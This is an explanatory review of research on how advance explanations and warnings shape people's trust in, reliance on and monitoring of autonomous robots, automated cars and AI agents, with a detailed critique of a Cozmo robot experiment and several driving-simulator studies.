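# How Advance Explanations of Autonomous Systems Affect Trust and Reliance Over Time

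## Trust, reliance and attention when people supervise autonomous systems

An advance explanation is information that people receive about what an autonomous system will do, why, or how well, before they see it act. It can come from owner's manuals, safety briefings, demonstration videos or the plans that some AI agents display before starting a task. Researchers in robotics, driving and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tested whether such information changes how closely people watch a system, how much they trust it and how much they leave to it. They have also asked whether any change lasts once people have seen the system at work.

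A technician who labels blood samples in a hospital laboratory might be asked to press a stop button if a new robot, which carries trays behind the bench, enters a yellow zone around the centrifuges. The technician still has to label samples but is now also a supervisor, a person responsible for watching an autonomous system and stepping in or reporting when it goes wrong. Each look at the robot takes time from labelling, and the technician will probably look often at first. *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2021) cites earlier observations of people who tested a new robot's abilities or watched it instead of doing their own work. Some of this is a novelty effect, a change in behaviour that occurs because a system is new to the person and that shrinks with exposure.

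### Trust, reliance and monitoring

Most of the field uses the definition of trust in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions are necessary, because the technician would not need to trust the robot if it were certain to stay out of the yellow zone, or if nothing bad could happen when it went in. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) likewise say in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that certainty and control take the place of trust when uncertainty or risk is missing.

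Reliance is behaviour that leaves a task to the system, such as accepting its output or not intervening. The technician relies on the robot by letting it cross the room. Monitoring is the attention the supervisor gives to the system instead of to other work. Lee and See connect trust to behaviour using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The technician believes that the robot has stopped short of the zone all morning, comes to trust it, and decides to finish a whole rack before looking up. Any of these steps can fail. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and others for whom switching it on is not worth the effort.

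Some writers define trust as an intention, or even as a behaviour. These definitions cause problems when studying explanations, because an explanation may well change what people believe without changing what they do.

A person can trust a system completely and still have to watch it. A car that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring is Level 2 on the scale of driving automation, from 0 to 5, maintained by the engineering society SAE. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trust in automated vehicles* that at Level 2 the human is formally driving the whole time and must supervise constantly. A driver who has never seen the car make a mistake must watch the road as closely as a sceptic, so an observer who judged trust by counting glances at the road would mistake compliance with this requirement for distrust. At Level 3 the driver may read or watch a video until the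 car signals them to take over, so a glance at the road is more of a choice and better evidence of what the driver thinks of the car.

People also sometimes rely on a system they do not trust. Suppose the technician saw the robot clip a chair yesterday and does not trust it at all, but has twenty urgent samples on the bench and so does not watch it. Kohn and colleagues note that busy people may rely on a system because they have no attention to spare, which looks the same as trust to an observer.

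People sometimes choose to rely on a system they distrust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner kept using a chatbot after it failed, ten hours before a meeting, to produce the investor presentation it had said it would make. A medical student who was given a made-up figure by a chatbot in a conversation about investing was not bothered: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." The sample includes only people who use chatbots every day, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after a bad error. The study therefore shows that some people rely on chatbots without trusting them, but not how common this is.

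In robotics, Goodrich and Olsen define a robot's neglect time as the average time it can work without human intervention before its performance falls below some threshold, and its neglect tolerance as the overall measure of how far one can leave it alone. Rosenthal and Carter, who had people play a computer game while supervising a small robot, use these definitions but also apply neglect tolerance to the person, meaning how willing someone is to do their own work while the robot acts. The robot's neglect tolerance and the person's can differ widely. For example, a robot might run safely for an hour while a technician beside it looks up every ten seconds.

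### Mental models and calibration

The technician's expectations of the robot depend on a mental model, a working understanding of what a system does and where it fails. The technician might believe that the robot follows the floor markings, stops for people and gets stuck behind trolleys. Parts of this model may be wrong, and parts will be missing. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations a person has encountered, not by hours or kilometres. A driver who has seen lane keeping only on wide motorway bends is still inexperienced after a thousand of them. Similarly, watching the robot in empty corridors for a week teaches the technician little about how it will behave at shift change, but an advance explanation can describe that situation beforehand.

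Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The opposite error is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. In their example, a group of paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Which error is worse depends on the system. In cars, Walker and colleagues see overtrust as the serious danger at the lower levels of automation, where the driver is the safeguard. At the highest levels, they see underuse as the more likely and milder problem.

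A rise in trust therefore doesn't prove that an explanation worked. If the technician already trusts the robot too much, a reassuring introduction makes the problem worse. Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for as much trust as possible, whatever the technology.

A person's trust can match a system's average capability and still be wrong for each task. Suppose the robot handles open floor very well but lift doors badly. A technician who trusts it moderately in both places will watch it too much on open floor and too little at lift doors. Lee and See define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They define functional specificity as how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system, and temporal specificity as how far it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A warning about lift doors could make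 the technician's trust much more specific without changing their overall trust score.

### Trust before and after first use

People form an opinion of a system before they use it. This is usually explained with Hoff and Bashir's model, which Walker and colleagues summarise and revise. The model describes three kinds of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as the weather or the person's self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Its initial part exists before any use, and its dynamic part develops as the person watches the system perform. Walker and colleagues find the border between situational and learned trust too blurred to be useful, and prefer a simpler split between the expectations people bring and the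 calibration that happens during use.

An introduction is an advance explanation that people receive once, before they first use a system. It affects initial learned trust. According to Walker and colleagues, this is the trust a person has at the start of the first session, and the person then revises it by observing the system. Models of belief updating describe how quickly the starting level loses influence.

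The introduction is seldom the only influence on initial trust. In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust in fully automated driving systems*, Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023) asked 206 Japanese drivers to rate nine car brands and then imagine a fully driverless car from each. The more the drivers trusted a brand, the more they trusted its imagined car, with a standardised coefficient of 0.65. Each driver gave both ratings in the same sitting, so a general tendency to give high or low ratings could explain part of the link. Even so, the hospital should assume that the technician has heard things about robots, and about this manufacturer, before the information sheet arrives.

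According to research on human relationships that Lee and See review, dispositional trust matters most while the situation is ambiguous and less as people get to know each other. It is also a poor predictor of who will miss a failure. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests.

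### Kinds of advance explanation

Advance explanations take several forms. For the hospital robot they might look like this:

- A rule the system follows: "The robot keeps out of the yellow zone."
- A reliability figure: "The robot completes 97 of every 100 deliveries without help."
- A list of limits and their causes: "The robot may miss glass doors, because its laser passes through glass."
- A plan for the next action: "The robot will now take the tray to the north door and wait there."
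- A set of example behaviours: the technician watches short clips in which the robot meets a person, a closed door and an abandoned trolley.

Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance (what a system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The figure of 97 in 100 describes only performance. The remark about glass doors adds process because it explains the failure, so a technician can guess that a glass partition will be a problem too. The clips show performance, and viewers have to infer the process. Lee and See stress that people draw such inferences all the time, and that trust suffers when the inferences do not fit what people then see. They also report that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, though much of the evidence concerns trust between people. If this also applies to autonomous systems, trust based only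 on a reliability figure should hold up poorly after the first visible failure.

Each kind also involves choices. Rosenthal and Carter gave people a one-line rule rather than a summary of their robot's path or its policy for every square of the floor. They chose the rule because it was easy to remember and did not invite people to credit the robot with goals and mental states. In a separate paper, *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation*, Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter compared how well several kinds of description helped people anticipate a robot's path.

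A live status display shows the technician information such as the robot's current speed or battery level while the behaviour is happening, for as long as the technician looks at it. An advance explanation comes before the behaviour, so the technician has to remember it until it is needed.

The definition also excludes explanations given after the event. In *When Robots Say No* (Hunt, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help them straight away. When the robot gave a reason, trust fell about as far as it did without one, but recovered better over time. An explanation at that stage can only repair lost trust. Hunt did not test whether a warning at the start of the mission would have reduced the drop.

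Supervisors also receive orders, such as "Press the button if the robot enters the yellow zone." This order explicitly states only what the technician should do, but watching one zone implies that trouble is likely there. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of an explanation therefore has to give the same order to the people who receive no explanation.

### How researchers measure the outcomes

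Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust in automation. Questionnaires are the most common, and the most common kind is one that researchers wrote for their own study, which makes results hard to compare. The most popular published scale, a twelve-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, is biased towards positive answers and less sensitive than some alternatives. Questionnaires also either interrupt the task or rely on memory afterwards. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants in most earlier studies rated their trust at the end of the experiment. A single final score cannot show whether an introduction affected trust for two minutes or for the whole session.

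The timing of trust measurements can determine the result. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether early or late failures in a session harm trust more. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, attribute the conflict to differences in method. A questionnaire at the end makes late failures look worse because they are fresh in memory. Summing ratings over the session makes early failures look worse because the sum includes the slow recovery afterwards, whereas a session with a late failure ends before much of the recovery has taken place. Ebinger and colleagues compared ratings just before and just after a failure and found drops of 31% for early failures and 35% for late ones, which is not a significant difference. With about twenty drivers in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

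People's reports often do not match their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists several such cases, including a study of people who answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot. The researchers in that study then coined the term "trust reliance paradox". Rosenthal and Carter's questionnaires likewise did not detect differences that were clear in their participants' behaviour.

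Gaze is a more direct measure of monitoring. Eye-tracking glasses record what share of the time drivers look at the road, without interrupting them. Gaze is a less reliable measure of trust. Ebinger and colleagues report that some driving studies find that people who trust a system look at it less, while others find no correlation. The Level 2 driver is one reason to expect mixed results. Boredom is another, since Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people with too little to do may routinely check on a system. People also look at a new robot because it is interesting.

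Performance on a second task is an indirect measure of attention. If the technician labels fewer samples while the robot is in the room, the drop roughly indicates how much attention went to monitoring it. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* summarises the usual finding, which is that people respond faster on the other task when they trust the system. But people also get better at the task with practice while they are getting used to the robot, so only a comparison group with equal practice can separate the effect of trust from that of practice. A high score also doesn't show that the supervisor was right to monitor the robot less, because the experimenter still has to know whether the supervisor missed any errors.

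Interventions and takeovers, in which a person resumes control from an automated system, are easy to count and time, but their number depends on more than trust. Lee and Moray, whose work Kohn and colleagues review, proposed that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the job, so a driver who lacks confidence in their own driving may leave on a system they distrust. Takeover time is even harder to interpret, because a slow response to an alarm may mean that the driver trusted the car too much to be ready, or that the driver was holding a cup of coffee. The evidence linking response time to trust is mixed, and Kohn and colleagues cite a recommendation to use this measure with caution.

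The number of times people intervene can be a misleading measure of their trust in an AI agent. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of people who use Claude Code, its programming agent. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent work without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They probably interrupt more because they have stopped checking each action beforehand and now step in when they see something wrong, not because they trust the agent less.

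The more informative experiments take several measures at once. Ebinger and colleagues put 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car with videos to watch, and asked them to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7 eight times per drive. When the researchers added heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing money, all the measures changed together. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8, takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the video dropped from 42% to 27%. After an outright failure, in which the car swerved into the next lane, monitoring rose and soon fell back, but trust was still climbing several ratings later. Ebinger and colleagues could not establish whether trust and attention really recover at different speeds, but someone with only the gaze data would have concluded that the failure no longer affected drivers, even though their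 trust was still recovering.

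## Attention during first encounters: an experiment with an unfamiliar robot

If people stare at a new robot because they do not know what it will do, telling them beforehand should let them get back to their own work sooner. Rosenthal and Carter, of Carnegie Mellon University, tested this idea in an experiment they presented in November 2020. They concluded that an explanation helps to counteract the novelty effect when people first meet a robot, and that the benefit is gone by the third trial, but their results support a weaker conclusion.

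### Two tasks and one extra clause

Sixty adults aged 19 to 61 took part, one at a time. They played Snake on a laptop, a game in which the player steers a growing chain of squares towards food and loses if its head hits a wall or its own body. On the table to their left, a small robot called Cozmo repeatedly crossed a colourful map about a metre square, taking about a minute each time. Participants had to press a yellow button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square on the map. They could not pause the game, so they had to look away from it while it was running to check on the robot.

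Everyone saw a map of ancient Egypt with ten water squares to report, then a space map with three comets to report, and then a city map with five streets to report. On one map the robot stayed off these squares, on another it entered one early in the crossing, and on another it entered one late. Rosenthal and Carter varied which map had which path, so that equal numbers of people saw each of the six possible orders of the paths.

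Half of the participants heard only which map the robot would cross and what to report. For the space map, they were told, "Hit the button if Cozmo hits the comets." The others also heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets", and their instruction ended with the word "anyway". Both groups had to report the same event, but the extra words implied that the robot would seldom enter the comet squares and that any entry was a mistake. Without those words, a visit to a comet might be part of the robot's normal route, and the participant's task was to count such visits.

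The explanation was not strictly true, because Cozmo could not sense where it was on the map. It followed a path, including the errors, that the experimenter had selected.

Between maps, the experimenter changed a strip of coloured tape on the robot's back, out of participants' sight, so that they would think they were meeting three different robots. She also repeated the explanation just before each map, so forgetting cannot account for any loss of effect by the third map.

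Rosenthal and Carter predicted that explanations would improve play overall (H1), matter most while the robot was new (H2), and raise trust ratings (H3). They also predicted that the robot's errors would lower trust, as measured by both play and ratings (H4).

To measure play, the researchers took two 20-second windows from each crossing, one centred on the moment of the map's scripted early error and the other on the moment of its late error. At most one window contained an actual error, so the other served as a comparison. In each window, they counted key presses and game deaths and measured the average time between key presses. They inferred attention to the robot from slower or clumsier play, and did not track eye movements.

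### Results for play and for trust ratings

The table gives the main results. F is the size of the differences between conditions relative to the ordinary variation among measurements, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Measure | Explanation, all maps together | Interaction of explanation and map | Error by the robot |
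|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | Not significant | F = 3.161, p = 0.045 | F = 3.112, p = 0.080 |
| Time between key presses | Not significant | Not significant | F = 4.868, p = 0.029 |
| Game deaths | Not significant | F = 4.374, p = 0.0139 | Not significant |
| Time to report an error | Not significant | None reported | Does not apply |
| "I trust this robot" | Not significant | Not significant | F > 12, p < 0.0001 |

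The explanation made no overall difference to how people played, so the results did not support H1. Support for H2 comes from the two interactions. On the Egypt and space maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and died less often than those who had not, while on the city map the two groups were about the same.

An interaction shows only that the gap between the groups varies across the three maps. Finding where a gap exists requires comparing the groups on each map, and none of these pairwise comparisons was significant. However, the caption to Rosenthal and Carter's chart describes the difference in key presses on the first two maps as significant.

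The two measures of key pressing are also nearly equivalent, because fewer presses in 20 seconds means a longer average gap between presses. Yet the interaction with the explanation was significant only for the number of presses, and the effect of robot errors only for the gaps between them. Since such similar measures gave different results, the effects are probably close to the limit of what a study of 60 people can detect.

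The number of tests is another reason for caution. Rosenthal and Carter tested for an interaction between explanation and map in three measures of play. The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0167. The interaction meets that threshold for game deaths but not for key presses. If the time taken to report errors is counted as a fourth measure of attention, the threshold falls to 0.0125 and neither result meets it. This correction is strict, especially for measures that overlap, and Rosenthal and Carter did predict in advance that the effect would fade. But they also analysed sixteen questionnaire items, and mention no correction across all these measures. It is fair to treat the fading as a plausible result that needs repeating, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

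The better play did not visibly harm supervision. Participants reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately, and those who had heard the explanation took no longer than the others. However, the supervision was easy, with at most one event a minute on a map within arm's reach, so a harder task might have revealed some neglect.

After each crossing, participants rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7. Errors strongly affected these ratings. After seeing an error, people trusted the robot less and found it less dependable and reliable. The explanation had no main effect on any item, which contradicts H3. Its effect was closest to significance for "I am wary of the robot" (p = 0.068).

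In Rosenthal and Carter's results, the questionnaire was much more sensitive to robot errors than game play was, as the table shows. Yet they write in their introduction that the surveys showed no difference in trust between crossings with and without errors, and infer that game play picks up subtle changes that surveys miss. That inference is defensible only for the explanation, which had some effect on game play but none that they could detect on trust ratings.

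The explanation did change how people interpreted an error. Agreement with "The robot was malfunctioning" was low even after a crossing with an error, averaging about 2.2 out of 7, compared with 1.5 after a crossing without one. It was highest among people who had heard the explanation and then seen the robot break its rule (F = 3.205, p = 0.045 for the interaction). Rosenthal and Carter's summary table lists this as an interaction between map and error, but the comparisons in their text fit an interaction between explanation and error. The result makes sense because entering a comet square is a fault only if the robot was supposed to stay out.

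### From key presses to trust

Rosenthal and Carter's conclusion depends on three assumptions that are each open to doubt: that people who play worse are paying more attention to the robot, that people who pay more attention to it trust it less, and that people are familiar with it by the third map.

Snake is a reasonable but noisy measure of attention. A snake moving in a straight line needs no key presses. A good player ends up with a longer snake, which is harder to keep alive, so a death can result from playing well. Pressing the yellow button takes a hand away from the game, which alone could slow play around an error. Most of this noise affects both groups equally, so it is more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one.

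*Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (Zhu, 2020) measured attention more directly. Participants explored a grid on a screen and solved a sum at each move, while a robot behind them collected the coloured resources they needed. They had to turn round to check on the robot, and cameras recorded how long they spent watching it. Each person played three sessions. In one the robot collected in silence, in another it announced which colour it would collect next, and in another it also gave the reason.

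Among the 17 people with usable video, the share of time spent looking at the robot averaged 4.2% with silence, 3.3% with bare announcements and 2.5% with reasons. Zhu reports Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if the conditions differ than if they don't. Comparing reasons with silence gave a factor of 23, which is strong evidence of a difference. Comparing bare announcements with silence gave 0.44, which is weak evidence of no difference. Comparing all three conditions gave 1.05, which is no evidence either way.

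These results lean the same way as Rosenthal and Carter's, but they do not show that trust was the cause. Some of Zhu's participants said afterwards that they had turned round more often when the robot was silent because looking was the only way to find out what it was doing. When the robot spoke, they could listen instead. People who gained more trust in the robot did tend to look at it less, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.28) and the Bayes factor of 1.1 was inconclusive.

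Other studies do find a link between looking and trust. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, 35 people did a visually demanding task in a simulated automated car, and their gaze was consistently related to how much they said they trusted the automation. Sato, Inman and colleagues, at Old Dominion University and NASA, found that operators looked less at an automated task when they trusted its performance more. They found no such correlation for trust based on how the automation works or what it is for. This is a problem for explanations like Rosenthal and Carter's, because "programmed to avoid the comets" describes the robot's design and not how well it has performed.

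People sometimes pay less attention to a system while also trusting it less. *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants performed a tracking task by hand while an unreliable warning system helped them monitor a second task. When the tracking became harder, they paid less attention to the automation and trusted it less. Anyone who took reduced attention as a sign of greater trust would have wrongly concluded that trust had risen. In the first experiment, trust statistically accounted for part of the link between workload and attention, but the second experiment did not reproduce this result.

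Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, propose measuring people's trust in a robot by their engagement in their own task. Eleven students tried to keep a cursor inside a moving ball while supervising a simulated robot that picked items off grocery shelves. On an 11-point scale, their trust averaged 7.4 after the robot succeeded and 6.6 after it failed. Their engagement in the ball task also tended to drop after a bad experience with the robot, though in the fitted model the differences are small and the drop appears in only three of the four combinations of ball speed and robot action.

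The same model gives a reason to treat trust and engagement separately. About 92% of a person's trust carried over from one trial to the next, compared with only 19% of their engagement, which depended mostly on current conditions, such as the speed of the ball. If engagement simply reflected trust, the two should persist about equally. Mangalindan and Srivastava also report that people interrupted the robot less often than in an earlier experiment without the ball (a rate of 0.095 compared with 0.173), and suggest that the participants were dividing their attention. These figures are rough because there were only eleven participants, but they suggest that having something else to do can make people leave a robot alone.

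An experiment could instead have participants choose between monitoring the robot and earning a reward. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), participants decided at the start of each round whether to watch a robot, with the option of stopping it, or to do another task for extra points. This measure does not depend on skill at a game, but it misses brief glances, which are probably how most people monitor a robot while working.

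It is also unclear how much trust Rosenthal and Carter's task required. Trust in Lee and See's sense requires some vulnerability, but little was at stake when Cozmo entered a forbidden square. Pressing the button only made the computer beep to record the report, and the robot carried on. Rosenthal and Carter describe no penalty for missing an error. Participants who played more freely after the explanation may have expected few events to report, which is a useful expectation for a supervisor but different from trusting the robot with something that matters.

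### Familiarity and the third map

Technical constraints prevented Rosenthal and Carter from varying the order of the maps, so the third crossing was always on the city map. Any effect of that map could look like an effect of familiarity. The number of squares to watch is probably not the cause, since the explanation seemed to help on the maps with the most and the fewest. But the rule was odd on the city map, where a vehicle was supposed to avoid the streets, and people may have given less weight to an explanation that made less sense.

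Rosenthal and Carter pretended there were three robots to discourage participants from carrying a mental model over from one map to the next. This pretence also makes the results harder to interpret. If it worked, the third robot was as new to participants as the first, and they had become familiar only with the general type of robot and with doing two things at once. If participants saw through it, they had been watching one robot for two minutes. Rosenthal and Carter do not report checking what participants believed.

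Two minutes is a short time to get used to a robot. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), people with little experience of robots worked within reach of one. They stalled less and moved more freely after about 30 minutes, and that robot never failed or changed how it moved. Cozmo's third crossing is therefore better described as a slightly later point in a first encounter than as a test of experienced supervisors.

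Rosenthal and Carter also overstate their result on the third map. They write in their abstract that people with and without the explanation ended up "equally trusting", but a non-significant difference does not show equality. With 30 people in each group, a comparison on one map has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three quarters of a standard deviation or larger, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit that lasted to the third map. The pairwise comparisons were not significant on the first two maps either, so by the same reasoning the groups would have been equally trusting from the start.

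### Three ways for the gap to close

Suppose that the explanation really did help at first and that the gap then closed. At least three processes could have closed it, and they have different implications for anyone introducing a robot:

- **Learning without the explanation.** People who were told nothing watch the robot, work out how it behaves and relax. The explanation saved them some time.
- **Lost confidence.** People who heard that the robot avoids the squares see it enter one, and start to watch it more closely. The explanation gave them an expectation that did not survive.
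- **Practice at the game.** Everyone gets better at Snake, until a glance at the robot no longer costs key presses or lives. The explanation may still affect attention, but the game no longer shows it.

In their discussion, Rosenthal and Carter favour the view that participants without an explanation learned, improving until the lack of one no longer mattered. People can come to monitor a system less without any explanation. In *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), 75 people did a tracking task and a monitoring task at the same time over three sessions, with help from a signalling system that was right 70% of the time. Participants looked at the monitoring task less and less, and their trust in the system's performance grew. Presenting the system as "autonomy" rather than "automation" made no difference.

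It is less obvious what Cozmo's supervisors could have learned in two minutes. By the start of the third map, everyone had seen at least one error in two crossings, which is not a reassuring record. Perhaps they noticed that the robot never made more than one error per crossing, so they could stop paying attention to it after pressing the button.

Those errors are also the reason to take lost confidence seriously. Before the third map, 20 of the 30 people who heard the explanation had seen the robot break its rule once, and 10 had seen this twice. Their malfunction ratings suggest that they saw these errors as failures. After an early error, they also agreed more strongly than after an error-free crossing that they had spent more time watching the robot than playing Snake. But errors did not reduce their trust ratings detectably more than the other group's.

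Read literally, Rosenthal and Carter's introduction describes this process. They write that the people with an explanation played better on the first two maps than on the last, a decline in the informed group rather than an improvement in the uninformed one. They do not reconcile this with their discussion.

Participants practiced Snake for up to five minutes before the experiment, and they rated the double task as harder on the first map than on the later two (F = 4.161, p = 0.0182). Practice could even have closed a gap between the groups that the explanation did not create. If the informed group happened to include more good Snake players, it would have led at first and then lost its lead as the others caught up. Rosenthal and Carter report no scores from the practice session that could rule this out. But they found no main effect of map on any measure of play, so there is no clear sign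 that participants improved overall.

The data could separate lost confidence from the other two processes, because only lost confidence would make the informed group's play worse, but Rosenthal and Carter do not report a test of the change within either group. Learning and practice are harder to tell apart. Both would improve the uninformed group's play, and nobody played Snake without a robot to watch, so the experiment did not measure how much improvement comes from practice alone. The absence of any overall change across maps could mean that one group improved while the other declined, or that a harder map cancelled out a gain from practice.

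Rosenthal and Carter make two predictions that a larger experiment could test. Frequent errors or near misses should close the gap sooner, because they would force people to revise their mental models quickly. The explanation might stay useful for longer if people had a more demanding task of their own, because they would have no attention left for learning about the robot.

Such an experiment would need to shuffle the order of the maps, record where people look, and include a group who play Snake with no robot in the room. It should also give some of the informed participants a robot that never enters the forbidden squares. If these participants' advantage shrank as quickly as that of informed participants who saw errors, lost confidence could not be the main reason for the decline.

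## Favourable introductions and warnings about limits

Rosenthal and Carter gave people a favourable account of their robot, which may have freed some of the participants' attention for a minute or two. Manufacturers and employers, by contrast, often list what a system cannot do, hoping that the supervisor will watch it more closely and step in when necessary. In the hospital laboratory, the information sheet might warn that the robot can miss glass doors. This warning can prevent a collision only if the technician learns to expect trouble at glass doors, looks up when the robot approaches one, recognises that it has not detected the glass, and presses the stop button in time.

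Each of these four steps depends on the one before it. As an invented example, if each step succeeded nine times in ten, the warning would work only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A warning can therefore change what people believe, or even where they look, and still fail to prevent many accidents. Most experiments measure only one or two of the steps, and most of the relevant experiments use automated cars.

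### From warning to expectation

People do not always take in a warning. Researchers at Ulm University prepared 23 of 47 people for malfunctions in a simulated Level 3 car. They told this group that large reflective surfaces, such as the white side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors, and that the car would then pull over and stop. The group also experienced a malfunction in a practice drive. The other 24 people heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

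About half of each group then experienced a malfunction during the main drive and rated how much they had expected it on a seven-point scale. The prepared drivers averaged 3.82 and the others 2.39, a large difference (1.32 standard deviations). The prepared drivers had been through the same event earlier in the session, but their average was still slightly below the middle of the scale.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested more thorough warnings on a rural test track in Sweden. Their 76 drivers were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing driving automation. Sixteen read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. The other 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a class between one day and two weeks before the drive. They learned that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would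 have to brake or steer around them.

For half an hour, the test car followed another car at up to 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved, revealing a full garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

Despite the warning, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, according to a follow-up analysis cited in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021). One driver who had read the manual and then hit the bag complained of not knowing that the car would not steer around such objects.

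The corresponding figure for the drivers who avoided the object is unclear. Pipkorn and colleagues write that 74% of them "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention by the car, but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. If the sentence is correct as written, many of these drivers also expected the car to intervene, or were unsure whether it would, and acted anyway.

The drivers had also watched the car for thirty minutes, and its behaviour seemed to contradict the warning. Some who crashed said they had trusted the car because it kept its lane and distance steadily, and one mentioned that it had always braked for the car in front. Detecting a stationary object is a different problem from following a moving car, though it was natural to expect a car that did one well to do the other.

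Itoh found a similar error in a 2012 simulator experiment on adaptive cruise control. Drivers who had repeatedly seen the system slow down behind stopping cars seemed to conclude that it would also brake for cars that were already stationary, which it could not do. A warning about stationary objects should therefore probably explain why this inference is wrong.

### Effects on monitoring

Körber, Baseler and Bengler's *Introduction Matters* is the best-known evidence that an introduction changes monitoring. They gave 40 people an introduction designed to either raise or lower their trust in a simulated Level 3 car. The participants then went on a 17-minute motorway drive with another task to do, and at one point they had to take over to avoid a collision.

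Drivers given the trust-promoting introduction spent less time looking at the road and the instruments, and more on the other task, than those given the trust-lowering one. They took 1,154 milliseconds longer on average to take over when they had to. Their smallest time to collision (the time left before impact if nothing changes) was 933 milliseconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, while none of the drivers given the trust-lowering introduction did. If there were 20 drivers in each group, a difference in collisions this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and the absence of collisions in the trust-lowering group would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

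The two introductions differed in their video, written description and introductory drive, according to FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article by a company that sells driving simulators. Both groups watched a video about automated driving, but the trust-lowering version ended with someone calmly taking over from the car. In the written description, a takeover was possible at any time for the trust-lowering group, and possible but unlikely for the trust-promoting group. Both groups had to respond to a takeover request during the two-minute introductory drive. The road was empty for the trust-promoting group, while the trust-lowering group had to avoid a broken-down car at short notice.

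The second group had therefore practised an emergency much like the later one. That practice could explain some of the faster takeovers and the absence of collisions, even if the words had no effect. It is a less obvious explanation for the difference in gaze, although a near miss in the first two minutes might make anyone look up more often. The experiment shows that a short package of video, text and practice can change monitoring and safety, but not how much each part contributes.

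Körber, Baseler and Bengler's result on optional takeovers is also hard to interpret. The drive included two harmless situations in which taking over was optional. According to the abstract, the trust-promoting group's odds of overruling the car were 3.65 times higher in one and 5 times higher in the other. Read literally, this means the people who had more reason to trust the car interfered with it more, the opposite of what their gaze would suggest. But FAAC reports that the trust-lowering group took control more often. The abstract may have the odds reversed, or "overrule" may have a narrower meaning than taking control. Until someone resolves this, the optional takeovers should not count as evidence for either view.

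*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) reports a larger American experiment, in which researchers trained 96 people to expect either a high or a low level of steering assistance from a Level 2 car. Half of each group then drove a car that matched what they had been told to expect, and half drove one that did not.

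Drivers could easily feel the difference between the cars in *Driver Expectations for Control Errors, Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. Russell explains that the high-capability version stayed in the centre of the lane and needed little help, while the low-capability version weaved from side to side and the driver often had to correct it.

On public roads, drivers who had been led to expect high capability were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever version of the system they used. So a favourable description influenced drivers, at least for a while, even when the car was less capable than described. The drivers did not rehearse an emergency beforehand, so the information they received is a more plausible cause of their behaviour than it is in Körber, Baseler and Bengler's experiment. However, keeping hands on the wheel is only part of supervision, because a driver can hold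 the wheel while looking at a phone.

An accurate favourable description can have the same effect. The high-expectation training was accurate for half of the people who received it, and they too took their hands off the wheel, which Level 2 drivers are supposed to hold. Russell and colleagues recommend describing the technology as accurately as possible. Their results suggest that manufacturers should also explain what the driver still has to do, because people may otherwise infer their duties from how capable the car sounds.

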